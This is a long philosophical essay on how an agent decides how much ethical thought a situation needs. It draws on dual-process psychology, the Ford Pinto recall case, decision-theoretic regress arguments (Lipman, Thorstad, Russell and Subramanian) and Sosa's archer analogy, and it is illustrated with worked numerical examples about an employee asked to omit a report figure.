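# Deciding how much ethical thought a situation needs: can an agent's own judgement be trusted?

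## What the question is and how the regress arises

People settle most ethical matters without deliberating, as when they hand back extra change or keep a friend's secret. A few situations deserve more thought, so anyone capable of both quick and deliberate judgement has to decide which kind a situation needs before judging it. That decision can also be wrong, and checking it seems to require a further decision about how much checking to do. Philosophers, psychologists and designers of AI systems have all encountered this problem, mostly under different names.

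An employee is finishing a quarterly report when her manager asks her to leave out one figure, the number of customer complaints from a single region. The omission may be harmless, since every report leaves out thousands of figures and this one may be provisional, or it may remove the one number that would have alerted readers to a dangerous product. Troubling requests are not rare. In a US survey by the law firm Outten & Golden (2026), 21% of respondents said that an employer had at some time pressed them to compromise their ethical standards, a figure that can include only people who noticed the pressure.

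The employee can evaluate the request in two ways. Fast evaluation is a quick ethical verdict that comes from intuition, habit or a stored rule. She might think that managers trim reports all the time, so this is fine. Slow evaluation is a verdict that comes from deliberate, effortful reasoning about the particular case. She would ask who relies on the report, what they will conclude without the figure, and why the manager wants it gone. The routing decision determines which kind of evaluation the request gets, and she may make it without being aware of it. If she deletes the figure without stopping to think, she has still routed the request to fast evaluation.

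Dual-process theories explain thinking as an interplay of quick, effortless processes and slow, effortful ones. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, notes that an educated adult can say in a split second what half of $100 is, or whether a toddler should drink beer, while other problems take laborious inference. The philosopher Stephen Butterfill gives a minimal version of the theory in the *Appendix* to a set of lectures on moral psychology. Two processes are distinct if the conditions that trigger them, and the answers they give, do not completely overlap. One is faster if it demands less attention, working memory and self-control. Speed in this sense is a matter of degree, and it does not determine what a verdict is based on. Many psychologists have linked intuition to moral rules and deliberation to cost-benefit reasoning, in which a person chooses by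 comparing the foreseeable good and bad outcomes of each option. *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)* reports that those links replicate inconsistently.

De Neys points out that every dual-process theory needs a switch, a mechanism that moves a thinker from intuition to deliberation, and back again once further thought no longer helps. Psychologists have run many experiments on this mechanism, but its failures at work are easier to see in a single case.

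Dennis Gioia joined the Ford Motor Company in 1972 with strong ethical views. He had demonstrated against the Vietnam war and attacked corporate conduct in his business-school classes, and he took the job hoping to change business from the inside. A year later he was coordinating about 100 active recall campaigns and watching incoming reports for new safety problems. Gioia (2013) recalls in *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* that a few of those reports described Pintos, a small Ford model, burning after low-speed rear-end collisions. He looked for either a high frequency of cases or a directly traceable cause before labelling something a problem, and the Pinto reports had neither. One report, which came with photographs of a burned-out car in which several people had died, disturbed him, but he filed it without flagging it.

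That was a miss, a situation that needed slow evaluation and got only fast evaluation. The account is Gioia's own recollection, written long afterwards when he had reason to explain himself, so it illustrates the failure but is weak evidence of what caused it. Still, a lack of values seems an unlikely cause, because he had plenty and nothing in his routine prompted him to apply them to the file. Most models of ethical decision-making in organisations assume that people recognise an ethical dilemma when they meet one, an assumption Gioia came to doubt.

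Psychologists call the missing ability moral sensitivity. In *Moral sensitivity in business*, Schmocker, Tanner and colleagues (2021) define it as the ability to identify moral issues at work and to give them importance. A person who does not notice that a moral value is at stake has no reason to question what she is doing. The researchers cite a study by Jennifer Jordan in which business managers, compared with academics, were less likely to detect moral issues than business issues in ambiguous stories. Their own questionnaire avoids the words "moral" and "ethical" because those words would alert people to what they are supposed to notice unaided, and ordinary work supplies no such prompt. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* argues that it is not unusual for people to overlook a value they hold, partly because they give customary behaviour no further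 thought and partly because some situations are untypical examples of the value concerned. Leaving a number out of a report fits both descriptions, since people do it every week and it does not look much like lying.

### Three ways to route, and the trouble with each

Suppose the employee decides quickly how much thought the request needs. This takes little effort, and people presumably do it nearly all the time. But that decision may share the faults of the quick ethical judgement it is meant to check. If long habit makes her comfortable with trimming reports, the same habit will make the request seem to need no thought.

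A natural fix is to evaluate unfamiliar problems slowly, since fast processes do badly on them. Butterfill's lecture notes *Cognitive Miracles* point out that this is difficult because which problems are unfamiliar depends on how the fast processes work, and in ethics we arguably do not know how they work. How novel a problem looks is a poor guide. Chess looks thoroughly unnatural, yet expert players rely on fast processes to win at it. The notes offer two signals that an agent can use without knowing how the fast processes work. One, from the psychologist Robin Hogarth, is the quality of past experience, which should be representative of the present case and include plenty of valid feedback. The other, from Joshua Greene, is disagreement about what to do among people who know the facts. By Hogarth's test, the employee should be wary, because she may have cut hundreds of figures from reports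 without ever learning what readers did without them. But she has to think of applying the test, and she won't when a request looks routine.

Suppose instead that she routes slowly. To find out whether the missing figure matters, she has to ask who relies on it and what they will conclude without it, which are the same questions she would ask in a slow evaluation. Every situation then gets a slow evaluation, and the routing saves no effort. Daniel Kasenberg, a researcher in machine ethics, named this problem in *The Chidi Anagonye Problem in Machine Ethics* (2019) after an ethicist in the television comedy *The Good Place* who reasons about every choice so exhaustively that he acts too late to do any good. Kasenberg had built an algorithm with this problem, which lets an artificial agent violate a set of explicit moral norms as little as possible when the norms conflict. It runs quickly with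 three or four norms but can take hours with seven or eight, because the running time grows exponentially with the number of norms.

The employee could choose something between no thought and hours of it, such as a minute for each request. But then she needs some way to settle on a minute, and as Kasenberg remarks, thinking about how to spend time also takes time.

The remaining option is to route fast and check the routing. Checking every routing decision takes much of the effort that fast routing was meant to save. Checking only some of them requires choosing which ones, and that choice is a routing decision about routing decisions. This leads to a regress, a series in which each decision seems to need a prior decision of the same kind. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, illustrates it with saving for retirement. A person must decide how much to save, but she can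 also decide how to deliberate about saving, how to select a way of deliberating, and how to go about that selection. Any reason for adding one level is equally a reason for adding the next.

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) used a similar regress against a general view of the mind, on which an act is intelligent only because intelligent reasoning came before it. Reasoning can also go well or badly, so on this view it too would need intelligent reasoning before it, and no intelligent act could ever begin. Ryle compares this to a world in which everybody must borrow money and nobody has any.

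An endless series is not always a defect. Every natural number has a successor, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* observes, few people have found that worrying. An endless series becomes objectionable when there is independent reason to think the domain is finite. An agent's time is finite, and each act of deciding uses some of it, so the regress is a problem if every level is something the agent has to do. If the higher levels are only facts about her, such as that she has good habits of attention, the series could go on forever without delaying her.

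### Stopping, stopping well, and what sort of decision it is

The regress stops in practice, since people do act, but one worry is whether anything better than fatigue justifies stopping where they do. Ryle argues that intelligence can lie in how someone does a thing, with no separate act of reasoning behind it. A person might then decide well how much thought a situation needs in the way that a good cook seasons well. Thorstad holds that each level has its own standard of rationality, so it can be rational to use a quick method even when it produces an irrational act. Other theorists have built formal models in which the series of levels converges to a limit.

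None of this shows that the stopping point is reliable, meaning right often enough for the stakes involved in the situations the agent meets. Gioia's cue stopped the regress, since he used it to decide which files to investigate further without deliberating over how to choose the cue. It was a sensible cue for wheels that fall off, but a bad one for a rare fire with no obvious failed part. Reliability depends on how well a router suits its surroundings, and no argument about the structure of decisions can ensure that fit.

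Another question is whether the decision at the stopping point is an ethical judgement or just routine organisation, like choosing which email to open first. Gioia's criterion looked like routine organisation, a way of getting through an impossible pile of files. Yet it also determined how much evidence of deaths it took before anybody asked what Ford owed the people driving its cars. One may reply that almost any use of attention has moral consequences, and that if consequences are enough to make a decision ethical, then going to bed early is an ethical decision too. The disagreement is about whether a decision counts as ethical because of its consequences or because of the considerations that went into it. The answer matters in practice because routine organisation can be left to a timer or an assistant, whereas an ethical judgement about what deserves thought would seem to sometimes deserve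 thought itself, and then the regress returns.

A rule can resolve one of these worries without resolving another. Giving every request thirty seconds of thought, for example, ends the regress, but it may work reliably in one office and badly in another. Stopping when the time is up isn't an ethical judgement, though the choice of thirty seconds may well have been one.

### Misses, false alarms and second checks

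The opposite error to a miss is a false alarm, where the router sends a situation to slow evaluation that did not need it. The two errors trade off, since a router can avoid every miss only by always overriding fast thinking. Thorstad therefore argues that good control of one's thinking has to accept some risk of both. Gioia felt the pressure to avoid false alarms. He could have recommended most of the vehicles on his list for recall on moral grounds, but Ford could not have recalled them all and stayed in business.

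An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose an agent meets 1,000 situations, of which 10 need slow evaluation, and the router is right 90% of the time on both kinds. It flags 9 of the 10 and misses 1. It also wrongly flags 99 of the other 990. Slow evaluation therefore receives 108 cases, of which only 9, about 8%, needed it.

That proportion is low mostly because the cases that matter are rare, rather than because the router is poor. Medical screening has the same arithmetic. Gigerenzer (2011) gives the example of a breast cancer test. Of 1,000 women, 10 have the disease and 9 of those test positive, but so do about 89 of the healthy women, so only 9 of the 98 positive results are real. The router also saves effort. If a slow evaluation takes twenty minutes, 108 of them take 36 hours, against 333 hours for all 1,000. Overall accuracy is a bad way to judge the router, because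 one that never called for slow evaluation would be right 990 times in 1,000, better than this one, but would miss all ten cases that mattered.

Suppose a second check reviews the 892 situations that the router cleared. It is also 90% accurate, and its errors are independent of the router's, which means it is no more likely than usual to fail on a case that the router got wrong.

| Check | Cases examined | Expected catches | Expected misses left | False alarms added |
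|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router | 1,000 | 9 | 1 | 99 |
| Second, independent | 892 | 0.9 | 0.1 | about 89 |
| Third, independent | 802 | 0.09 | 0.01 | about 80 |

The second check cuts the expected misses to a tenth but produces more false alarms for each case it catches. The router produced 11 per catch, the second check produces 99, and a third would produce 891. Leaving aside the labour of going through 892 cases again, the second check is worth having only if a miss is at least 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Missing a burning car is plainly that bad, but missing most of the things that people leave out of reports is not. Adding levels of checking therefore stops being worthwhile long before it stops being logically possible.

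This calculation assumes that the two checks make independent errors. If the second check has the same blind spot as the router, it also clears the missed case, so the expected misses stay at 1, and it may still add its 89 false alarms. Partial overlap is probably more usual. If half of the router's misses fall in a blind spot that the second check shares, the expected misses drop only to 0.55, and no number of further checks with the same blind spot will bring them below 0.5. An employee who rereads her own report an hour later is this kind of check, and so is a colleague who learned the job from the same manager. Someone who has to answer the customers' complaints would be a better check, even if that person were less careful.

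Ford's Pinto file went through more than one check. Gioia later saw a burned Pinto at a company depot, felt immediate revulsion, and put the case up for departmental review, although the file was thin. Everyone, including Gioia, voted against recommending a recall because the case did not fit the pattern of a recallable defect. When crash-test data on ruptured fuel tanks became known inside the company, the office reviewed the case again. It compared the Pinto with competing small cars, found it "merely the worst of a bad lot", and voted the same way. These meetings took time and effort, and they brought in more people and better information than the first filing had. But they considered whether the case met the standard for a recall, which was close to the standard that had let it pass the first time. For several years after he began teaching the case to business students, Gioia remained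 convinced that he had decided correctly, and he would not have counted it among his misses. He came to think only later that he should have done everything he could to get the cars off the road.

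## The cost of deciding how much to think: the regress in decision theory

Under decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, an agent weighs the possible outcomes of each option by their probabilities and takes the option with the highest expected value. This rule ignores the time and effort that the weighing takes. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the modern theory, pointed out in 1967 that a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π must compute the digit to follow the rule, even if the computation costs more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could account for the effort of thinking or whether that would lead to paradox.

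The economist Barton Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991) starts from Savage's question and shows how the regress arises. An agent can take $100, or she can take a payment that is nothing if a 500-digit number in front of her is prime and $200 if it is not. This choice is D0. In one sense she knows what the second option pays, because she has the number, but finding out would take a lot of arithmetic. D0 leaves out some of her options, such as testing the number on a computer or trying a few small divisors. Adding them gives a larger problem, D1. She may not know how long the test will take, or whether her computer can manage it, so she could also look for a better algorithm or learn a new programming language. Adding those options gives D2, and she may be unsure about them too.

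A theorist can't easily stop the regress by assuming that the agent finds the best way to decide. If she chooses actions imperfectly because finding the best one takes effort, that assumption would be odd, because finding the best way to decide takes effort too.

The philosopher Holly Smith (1991) asked in the subtitle of *Deciding How to Decide* whether there is a regress problem. Thorstad, who refers to her essay on what the problem could be, sets three requirements for a solution. It should identify which of the problems D0, D1, D2 and so on the agent faces, show that this problem normally has a rational answer, and make it plausible that an agent with limited time could face it. The last requirement is the hardest for a purely mathematical solution to meet.

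### What another thought is worth

Researchers in artificial intelligence usually start from the value of computation, which is the expected improvement in a decision from further thought, minus the cost of that thought. The definition comes from work by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald in 1991. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates it, the improvement is what the agent can expect if she carries out a computation and then continues optimally, and the cost covers all the computing involved. For a single step of thought, after which the agent has to act, the formula is:

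value of computation = E[value of the best option after thinking] − value of the best option now − cost of thinking

Here E[...] is the average over every result the thinking might produce. The agent should keep thinking as long as some computation has positive value, and otherwise act.

The employee whose manager wants the complaints figure left out of the report is first inclined to delete it. Suppose there is a 4% chance that twenty minutes of thought would show her this is an error. Avoiding the error would be worth 200 in whatever units she uses. In the other 96% of cases she deletes the figure anyway and gains nothing from thinking. The expected gain is 0.04 × 200 = 8. If giving up the twenty minutes is a loss of 3, the net value of thinking is 5, so she should think.

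In the formula, thinking has a benefit only if it might change what she does. The stakes would be far higher if the manager had asked her to hide a death, but thinking about it would be worth −3 if she would refuse at once and nothing could change her mind. A grave matter can therefore need very little thought. She could also refuse on suspicion, which takes little effort. If her loss from refusing a harmless request is less than about 3, this is better than thinking.

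Most thinking takes more than one step, so it matters how far ahead the agent looks. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) study a rule that treats each computation as if it had to be the last. They prove that, in their model, an agent following this rule never keeps thinking when the optimal policy would stop, but it often stops too early, because changing one's mind can take several steps. The employee could find out who reads the report, or why the manager wants the figure removed. If neither answer alone would change her mind, she would look into neither under the one-step rule, even if knowing both would be worth far more than the effort of finding out.

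Hay and colleagues also show that an optimal policy performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. If perfect information is worth 8 and each computation costs 1, that is at most eight computations on average. In individual cases, though, even an optimal policy can compute for longer than the decision is worth. In one example, an agent runs simulations to learn whether an option succeeds one time in three or two times in three. A success and a failure cancel out, leaving the agent exactly as unsure as before. The cost of those simulations can't be recovered, so if another simulation was worth running before, it still is.

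### Who estimates the 4%?

The employee can't use any of this without the numbers. If the time spent thinking is worth 3 and avoiding an error is worth 200, thinking is worthwhile only when the chance of an error is above 1.5%. An employee who estimates the chance at 4% when it is really 1% will waste twenty minutes on every request, and one who estimates it at 1% when it is really 4% will never look into any of them.

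In the prime number example, the value of finding out whether the number is prime depends heavily on the agent's initial estimate, although the arithmetic is equally laborious whatever her estimate is. If she thinks the number is as likely to be prime as not, finding out is worth $50 to her, because it raises her expected payment from $100 to $150. But only about one 500-digit number in 1,150 is prime. If she knows this, and has no reason to think that somebody picked the number to trick her, finding out is worth about 9 cents, and she will take the second option straight away.

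Estimating takes thought too, and the same formula applies to it. Suppose half of the requests she gets have a 4% chance of an error and half have a 1% chance, and she can't tell them apart at a glance. If she thinks about every request, she gains 5 on each risky one and loses 1 on each safe one, an average gain of 2. If she could sort them first and think only about the risky ones, she would average 2.5, so sorting a request is worth 0.5, or a little over three minutes of her time. Finding out whether half is the right proportion can't be worth more than that for a single request, and will usually be worth less.

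This suggests a reply to the regress: each higher level has less to gain, so some level is not worth entering. But the computation required does not shrink in the same way. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, observe that choosing which computations to run is often harder than the original problem. For example, in one of the simplest cases that Hay and colleagues analyse, an agent chooses between an option with a known success rate and one with an unknown rate. A success is worth 1, and each simulation of the unknown option reduces the agent's payoff by 0.01. The optimal policy runs at most 22 simulations, but to work out that policy by brute force, the agent has to consider all 276 tallies of successes and failures it might reach.

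Because the total gain is limited and each level has a minimum cost, only a limited number of levels can be worth entering. If perfect information about the request is worth 8 and each level costs at least 0.5, that number is at most sixteen. So the reply is right that the agent should stop somewhere.

The gains from thinking about how much to think shrink at each higher level for a single request, but not always across many requests. A cue that sorted requests without effort would save her 0.5 on each one, or 500 over a thousand requests, which is enough to justify about 55 hours spent looking for it. Thinking about how to route requests can therefore be worth far more than thinking about any one of them. Someone who never does it because no single request justifies it is making a mistake that she can't detect by looking at requests one at a time.

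It also matters whether the agent has to know that the next level isn't worth entering, or whether it only has to be true. If she has to know, she must estimate what the next level would gain, and making that estimate requires higher-level thinking, so the regress starts again. If it only has to be true, the regress stops, but she gets no guidance about when to stop thinking. Suppose two employees in different offices each delete a figure after a moment's thought and feel equally sure about it. In one office, such omissions are nearly always harmless, while in the other, 4% of them conceal something serious. The first employee stopped thinking at the right point and the second stopped too early, but neither can tell this from her own thoughts.

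An agent can sometimes use a rough bound when she lacks exact knowledge. With the numbers above, sorting a single request is never worth more than about 0.83, whatever the mix of risky and safe requests. An employee who knows that sorting takes ten minutes, which she values at 1.5, can skip it without knowing the mix. But the bound depends on the figure of 200 for an error, which she also had to get from somewhere.

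### Closing the hierarchy

Lipman looks for a set of options that already includes every way the agent could reduce her uncertainty about the options in the set. Mathematicians call such a set a fixed point, because the step that builds each level of the regress from the one before leaves it unchanged.

The infinite series D0, D1, D2 and so on does not generally reach a fixed point. For example, a procedure that performs one computation from the lowest level, then one from the next level up, and so on, belongs to no finite level, so it becomes an option only after all the finite levels are in place. The agent may be uncertain about this option too, so the construction has to continue. Lipman extends it through the transfinite numbers, which continue counting beyond the first infinity, and proves that a long enough series always reaches a fixed point if there is a limit on how much a single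 computation can reveal. Without that limit, there are always more possible computations than the model's states of uncertainty can cover, and no fixed point exists.

At the fixed point, the agent takes the option that looks best to her. The employee's options would include deleting the figure, thinking for a minute, and asking a colleague how long to think. Lipman argues that we can consistently call the agent's rationality limited while assuming that she chooses optimally by her own judgement, since the model already contains every way she has of improving her view.

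The modeller, not the agent, works through this hierarchy to find the right description of the agent, so the result does not require anyone to think an infinite series of thoughts. Thorstad still objects that with each added level, the problem looks less like one that a limited agent faces. He also reports a less encouraging result by Philippe Mongin, who found that a solution exists only if the agent's way of deliberating returns the same action in every state of the world, which means that it ignores evidence. Whether the regress can be solved therefore depends on the conditions assumed. The same is true of a parallel regress that arises from uncertainty about which norms to follow, which Trammell (2021) shows to converge if certain criteria hold.

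For the employee, the more serious limitation is that Lipman takes the agent's perceptions as given and places almost no restriction on them, so they may be badly wrong. He also expects them to depend on how a problem is laid out. A player with 45,000 strategies will probably notice if the first is worse than the second in every case, but may not notice if the better one is in row 20,000. The employee may similarly miss a complaints figure among thousands of other figures. Lipman also remarks that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself, so even an agent with the complete set of options relies on a decision procedure she has not fully checked.

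### Settling the policy in advance

A designer can spare the agent most of this. The statistician I. J. Good had proposed that a rational agent should maximise expected utility after taking the cost of deliberation into account. Russell and Subramanian think that this goes wrong if it means finding the best deliberation for each decision, because the finding also takes time. They propose looking for the best program instead. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that its machine could run would do better, on average, across the environments it may meet. In symbols, the best program is the l that maximises

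Σ p(E) × V(l, M, E)

where M is the machine, p(E) is the probability of environment E, and V is the value of what happens when the program runs there. V already reflects any time that the program spends thinking, or thinking about thinking, because a slow program acts late and gets worse results. The definition therefore never demands the impossible. Among all the programs that fit on a computer with eight megabytes of memory, at least one must have the best expected results in tournament chess, even if nobody can say which.

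Their worked example is a machine that reads the address on each letter and has to drop it into a bin before the next letter arrives. The machine has a quick procedure, which takes 2 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.2, a medium one (5 seconds, 0.5) and a slow one (7 seconds, 0.7). The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment within ten seconds. If the machine runs all three procedures in order and uses the best answer it has when the next letter arrives, it scores 0.25 on average. The other scores below are calculated the same way, including those for a quieter office where the next letter may take up to twenty seconds.

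| Program | Busy office (up to 10 seconds) | Quiet office (up to 20 seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Quick procedure only | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Medium procedure only | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Slow procedure only | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| Quick, then medium, then slow | 0.25 | 0.435 |

The slow procedure does worse than the medium one in the busy office and better in the quiet one, so a policy that is best in one place can be poor in another. Running all three does well in both. The machine also doesn't have to choose between them, since it already has a quick answer while it works on a better one. The employee could do something similar by leaving the figure in the draft for now and deleting it only if she later finds no reason to keep it.

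Fixing the policy ends the regress for the agent but leaves part of it to the designer. The computer scientist Sanmay Das points out that bounded optimality depends on an expected set of problems, and it is not obvious how to specify that set. Whoever set Ford's recall standard presumably did not expect the Pinto fires. Das adds that finding the best design is typically intractable even when the set is known. So designers also have to settle for less than the best design. They are still better placed than the agent, because they can think before the deadline arrives, and the same thinking serves everything the agent will ever do. Training can also set part of the policy, and people seem to learn from experience how much thought different situations need.

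Russell and Subramanian compare their proposal to the move in ethics from judging single acts to judging general policies. They find a similar idea in Daniel Dennett's writing on moral first aid, where the example is a philosophy department's procedure for admitting PhD students. Like Dennett, they conclude that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating. An agent that runs such a procedure may be unable to justify it and need not represent its purpose. In their definition, the utility function is external to the agent and sets the problem the designer has to solve.

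### What makes it rational to stop

Most people stop deliberating about how to decide without a designer having set the stopping point. In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, Hanti Lin (2014) takes the problem to be explaining what would make stopping rational. He compares it with an older regress about belief, in which each belief seems to need another to justify it. Some philosophers accept an endless chain of justifying beliefs, provided that nobody has to state it in full. Others hold that the chain ends in beliefs that need no other beliefs to justify them, or that a belief is justified by belonging to a coherent set rather than by a chain.

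Lin treats the problem in terms of internalism and externalism. An internalist holds that whatever makes it rational to stop deliberating must be available from the agent's own point of view. An externalist holds that a fact the agent has not verified, such as the reliability of her habits, can make it rational. Lin presents his solution as a new way of looking at two theories of rational choice that differ in this way. The standard Bayesian theory requires an agent's beliefs and preferences to cohere. According to the theory of adaptive rationality, how good a simple rule is depends on how well it suits the environment in which the agent uses it.

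The employee can achieve coherence easily, perhaps too easily. If she believes that omissions are harmless and wants to get on with her work, stopping at once fits everything else she thinks. A complacent employee therefore passes this test as easily as a wise one. The adaptive standard separates them because it depends on how well the habit works in offices like hers. But a careful person may fail it because she is in an unusual office and has no sign that it is unusual, and she can't tell when she stops whether she has met the standard. An auditor who sees the results a year later is better placed to apply it. This external standard is the right one for finding out whether someone's routing is reliable, since reliability depends on results. Whether she deserves criticism for stopping where she did is a separate question, and epistemologists, including Ernest Sosa, have long debated its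 counterpart for belief.

### Thorstad's two paradoxes

Thorstad pairs the regress with a second paradox, the problem of rational irrationality, in which a sensible way of deciding can produce an act that looks irrational. His example is a traveller who books the first hotel she finds that costs less than $150, lies within five miles of her conference, has at least three stars and serves breakfast. This is a reasonable way to choose without spending all evening on it. But it may lead her to reject an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, then book a barely adequate one at the top of her price range. The economist Frank Knight concluded in 1921 that it can be rational to be irrational when deliberation isn't worth the time and effort it takes.

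Most theorists of limited rationality avoid the paradox by calling an act rational whenever it results from appropriate deliberation. Thorstad objects with a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Evidence suggests that they monitor their thinking reasonably well on such problems, and even people who control their thinking well inevitably miss some errors. If they reasoned rationally about how to think, this view implies that their answer of 10 cents was also rational, which seems wrong.

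Another approach is to lower the standard, so that an act is rational if it is good enough. The social theorist Jon Elster responded to the regress in this way, arguing that at some level an agent should stop deliberating and settle for a satisfactory choice. Thorstad doubts that this helps, because the agent still has to decide what counts as satisfactory, in what order to look through the options, and when to revise her expectations. She can deliberate about each of these, so the regress continues.

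Thorstad's own view is that acts, ways of deliberating, and ways of choosing how to deliberate should be judged separately, each by whether it has the highest expected value at its own level. So the traveller's booking was irrational even though her method was rational, and this is not a paradox. He applies the view to a harder case, in which a mother with too little money concentrates on food, schooling and paying for electricity, borrows too much, and loses the family's home. He thinks she allocated her attention rationally, but that the loan was still an irrational choice and her family can blame her for it.

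The regress is then much less of a problem. An agent faces only the levels at which she has real options, probably the first few. Each of these is an ordinary decision problem with its own answer, and she doesn't have to solve them all at once. At a high level, such as the twelfth, the answer may be to do nothing, because deliberating would take too much effort and be too unreliable to be worth starting. She also doesn't need an elaborate theory of her own mind, since people may choose how to deliberate largely by responding to feelings that accompany thinking.

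Of the solutions, this is the most plausible account of what people do, and it describes Gioia's position fairly. Given his workload, he may have been rational to use a quick test for which reports to pursue, and still wrong to file away the report on the burned car. But it is unclear whose expectations determine the expected value at each level. If they are the agent's own, the complacent employee is deciding rationally how much to think. If they are those of somebody better informed, she is deciding irrationally and may have no way of finding out.

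These accounts show that it can be rational to stop thinking, but not that an agent will think as much as moral importance requires. All of them take the value at stake as an input. Suppose the employee cares only about trouble for herself, and an error would cost her 20. The expected gain from thinking falls to 0.8, well below the cost of 3, so given her values she should delete the figure at once. A designer who shared those values would build an agent that did the same. A decent employee can make the same choice if it doesn't occur to her that anyone might get hurt, because she too will then put the stakes at 20. To arrive at 200, she or whoever trained her must already have noticed that customers' safety might depend on a number in a quarterly report, and the theorems about stopping provide no way to notice this.

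## Whether a judgement nobody has checked can be trusted: Sosa's archer

Epistemologists similarly ask whether a person can know something if she has never checked that her way of forming beliefs is reliable. Externalists say she can, as long as it is reliable, while internalists say she also needs a reason that she can find by examining her own mind. In *Knowing full well*, Sosa (2008) uses the example of an archer to accommodate part of each view, and he develops it further in *Judgment and Agency* (2015). The archer has to decide which shots to attempt as well as how to aim, so the example also fits someone deciding whether to rely on a quick ethical judgement.

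### Hitting the target and choosing the shot

A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if the archer shoots skilfully, and apt if it hits because of her skill. Suppose a gust blows a skilful shot off course and another gust blows it back onto the bullseye. The shot is accurate and adroit but not apt, because it would have missed without the second gust. Sosa treats a belief as a shot at the truth. If the belief is true because of the believer's competence, she has what he calls animal knowledge, which requires no opinion about her own competence.

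An archer in a competition must shoot when her turn comes, but a hunter can wait for a better chance. A hunter's shot is well selected, or "meta-apt", if her skill at choosing shots leads her to take an appropriate risk. She can choose well and still miss, or choose badly and still hit through skill. For example, she might shoot in a storm after drinking, but the wind drops and she is just sober enough to aim properly.

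On Sosa's view, the best shots are fully apt, which means that the hunter hits through skill because her skill in choosing shots led her to shoot when her aim was good enough. A review of the 2015 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews distinguishes this from a shot that is apt and that the archer correctly believes is apt. The employee whose manager wants the complaints figure left out of the report may be right that she judges such requests well. But if she would have trusted her first impression whatever she thought of her own judgement, that opinion did not contribute to her success.

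In her case, the shot corresponds to a fast evaluation and the choice of shot to the routing decision.

| The hunter | The employee |
|---|---|
| Hits by luck | Deletes the figure without thinking, and it happens to be harmless |
| Hits through skill, but chose badly | Correctly sees that the figure is harmless, though she was exhausted and often misjudges such requests |
| Chose well, but misses | Wrongly deletes a figure of a kind that she nearly always judges correctly |
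| Hits through skill because she chose well | Judges correctly, and relied on her first impression because she recognised a kind of request she judges well |
| Holds her fire | Does not act on her first impression |

Someone counting bad results would blame the employee for the third case, even though she routed the request sensibly given what she could tell. The analogy is weaker in the last row. In Sosa's account, holding fire corresponds to suspending judgement, but an employee who turns to slow evaluation still intends to reach a verdict. She is more like a hunter who walks closer before shooting, which takes time and does not guarantee a hit.

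To choose well, the hunter has to judge her condition and surroundings as well as her aim. Buhr, Jansen and Kiesling, in *Manifesting One's Competences Successfully and Aptly*, explain that Sosa divides a competence into skill, shape and situation. A trained archer who is drunk still has her skill but is in bad shape, and in a high wind she is in a bad situation. The employee can probably tell when she is tired, but it is harder for her to tell whether omissions in her office are usually innocent, and her routing depends on both.

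Sosa's grades leave out what happens to other people when a verdict is wrong, which matters a great deal in ethics. In hunting, an acceptable risk depends on things like how many arrows are left and whether better targets are likely to appear. In *Telic Virtue Epistemology*, Sosa sets aside whether the shot feeds a starving family, and points out that an assassin's shot can be fully apt and also a horrible murder. By this standard, a 1% chance of error is the same risk whether the employee is judging a spelling mistake or a concealed danger to customers. A standard for ethical routing has to count the consequences for other people, so skill in choosing when to trust oneself isn't enough to make the choice morally good.

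### Does choosing need a skill above it?

A hunter can also choose shots well by luck or through skill. If a shot is better when the hunter has competently judged its chances, it seems better still when the hunter has also competently judged whether to trust that judgement, and so on at each higher level. Sosa accepts that a third level might improve a performance further, but he expects the returns to diminish quickly and human competence soon to run out. He doesn't think it is a flaw in people that they can't exceed human limits.

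An invented example shows when the returns diminish. Suppose the hunter hits 90% of her shots in calm air and 30% in gusty wind, and half of her chances come in each. If she takes every shot, she hits 60%. If she can tell calm from gusty 80% of the time and shoots only when she thinks it is calm, she hits 78% of the shots she takes, though her aim is no better. If she always judged the wind correctly, she would hit 90%, so any higher skill that helped her choose could add at most 12 points, less than the 18 she has already gained.

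But if she reads the wind correctly only 60% of the time, she hits 66% and could still gain 24 points. If she is right only 30% of the time, she hits 48% and would do better to shoot at everything. Sosa's reply therefore works best for people who already choose well. Someone who chooses badly could gain a lot from knowing when to distrust her own choices, but she may be no better at judging when to do so.

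Buhr and colleagues object that Sosa stops the regress by settling for animal knowledge at some level. The competence at the top works, but the agent has not assessed it, which satisfies an externalist but not an internalist. They consider whether assessing one's chances could be a basic ability that needs no support, like bending a finger, but reject this because the assessment is far more complex and draws on memories of how one did before. Without feedback, the employee may have no useful memories of this kind.

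Buhr and colleagues propose including the ability to check whether one's beliefs fit together. They illustrate this with Swampman, a creature from a thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson. Swampman comes into existence with normal human abilities but no beliefs. Suppose he arrives drunk and sees everything double. He can feel only one object where he sees two, and he hears a noise from only one of them, so he concludes that there is one object. This works because the drink has not affected his touch or hearing. The employee has no such independent evidence if her beliefs about omissions all come from the habits of one office. Buhr and colleagues concede that their amendment would satisfy an internalist but not a sceptic.

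### Kornblith's objection to reflection

In *On Reflection* (2012), the philosopher Hilary Kornblith argues that philosophers expect far too much of reflection. They ask a person to reflect on a belief before relying on it because the process that produced the belief may be unreliable. But reflection may be unreliable too, so the same reasoning would require the person to check the reflection, and then to check that check. Anyone who wants to stop after one round needs grounds for thinking that reflection is more trustworthy than the belief it examines.

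Kornblith also argues that reflection is not especially reliable. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a well-known example in 1977. Shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None of them mentioned its position when explaining their choice, and when asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had affected them. Asking them to reflect on their reasons would have been a poor way to detect the error.

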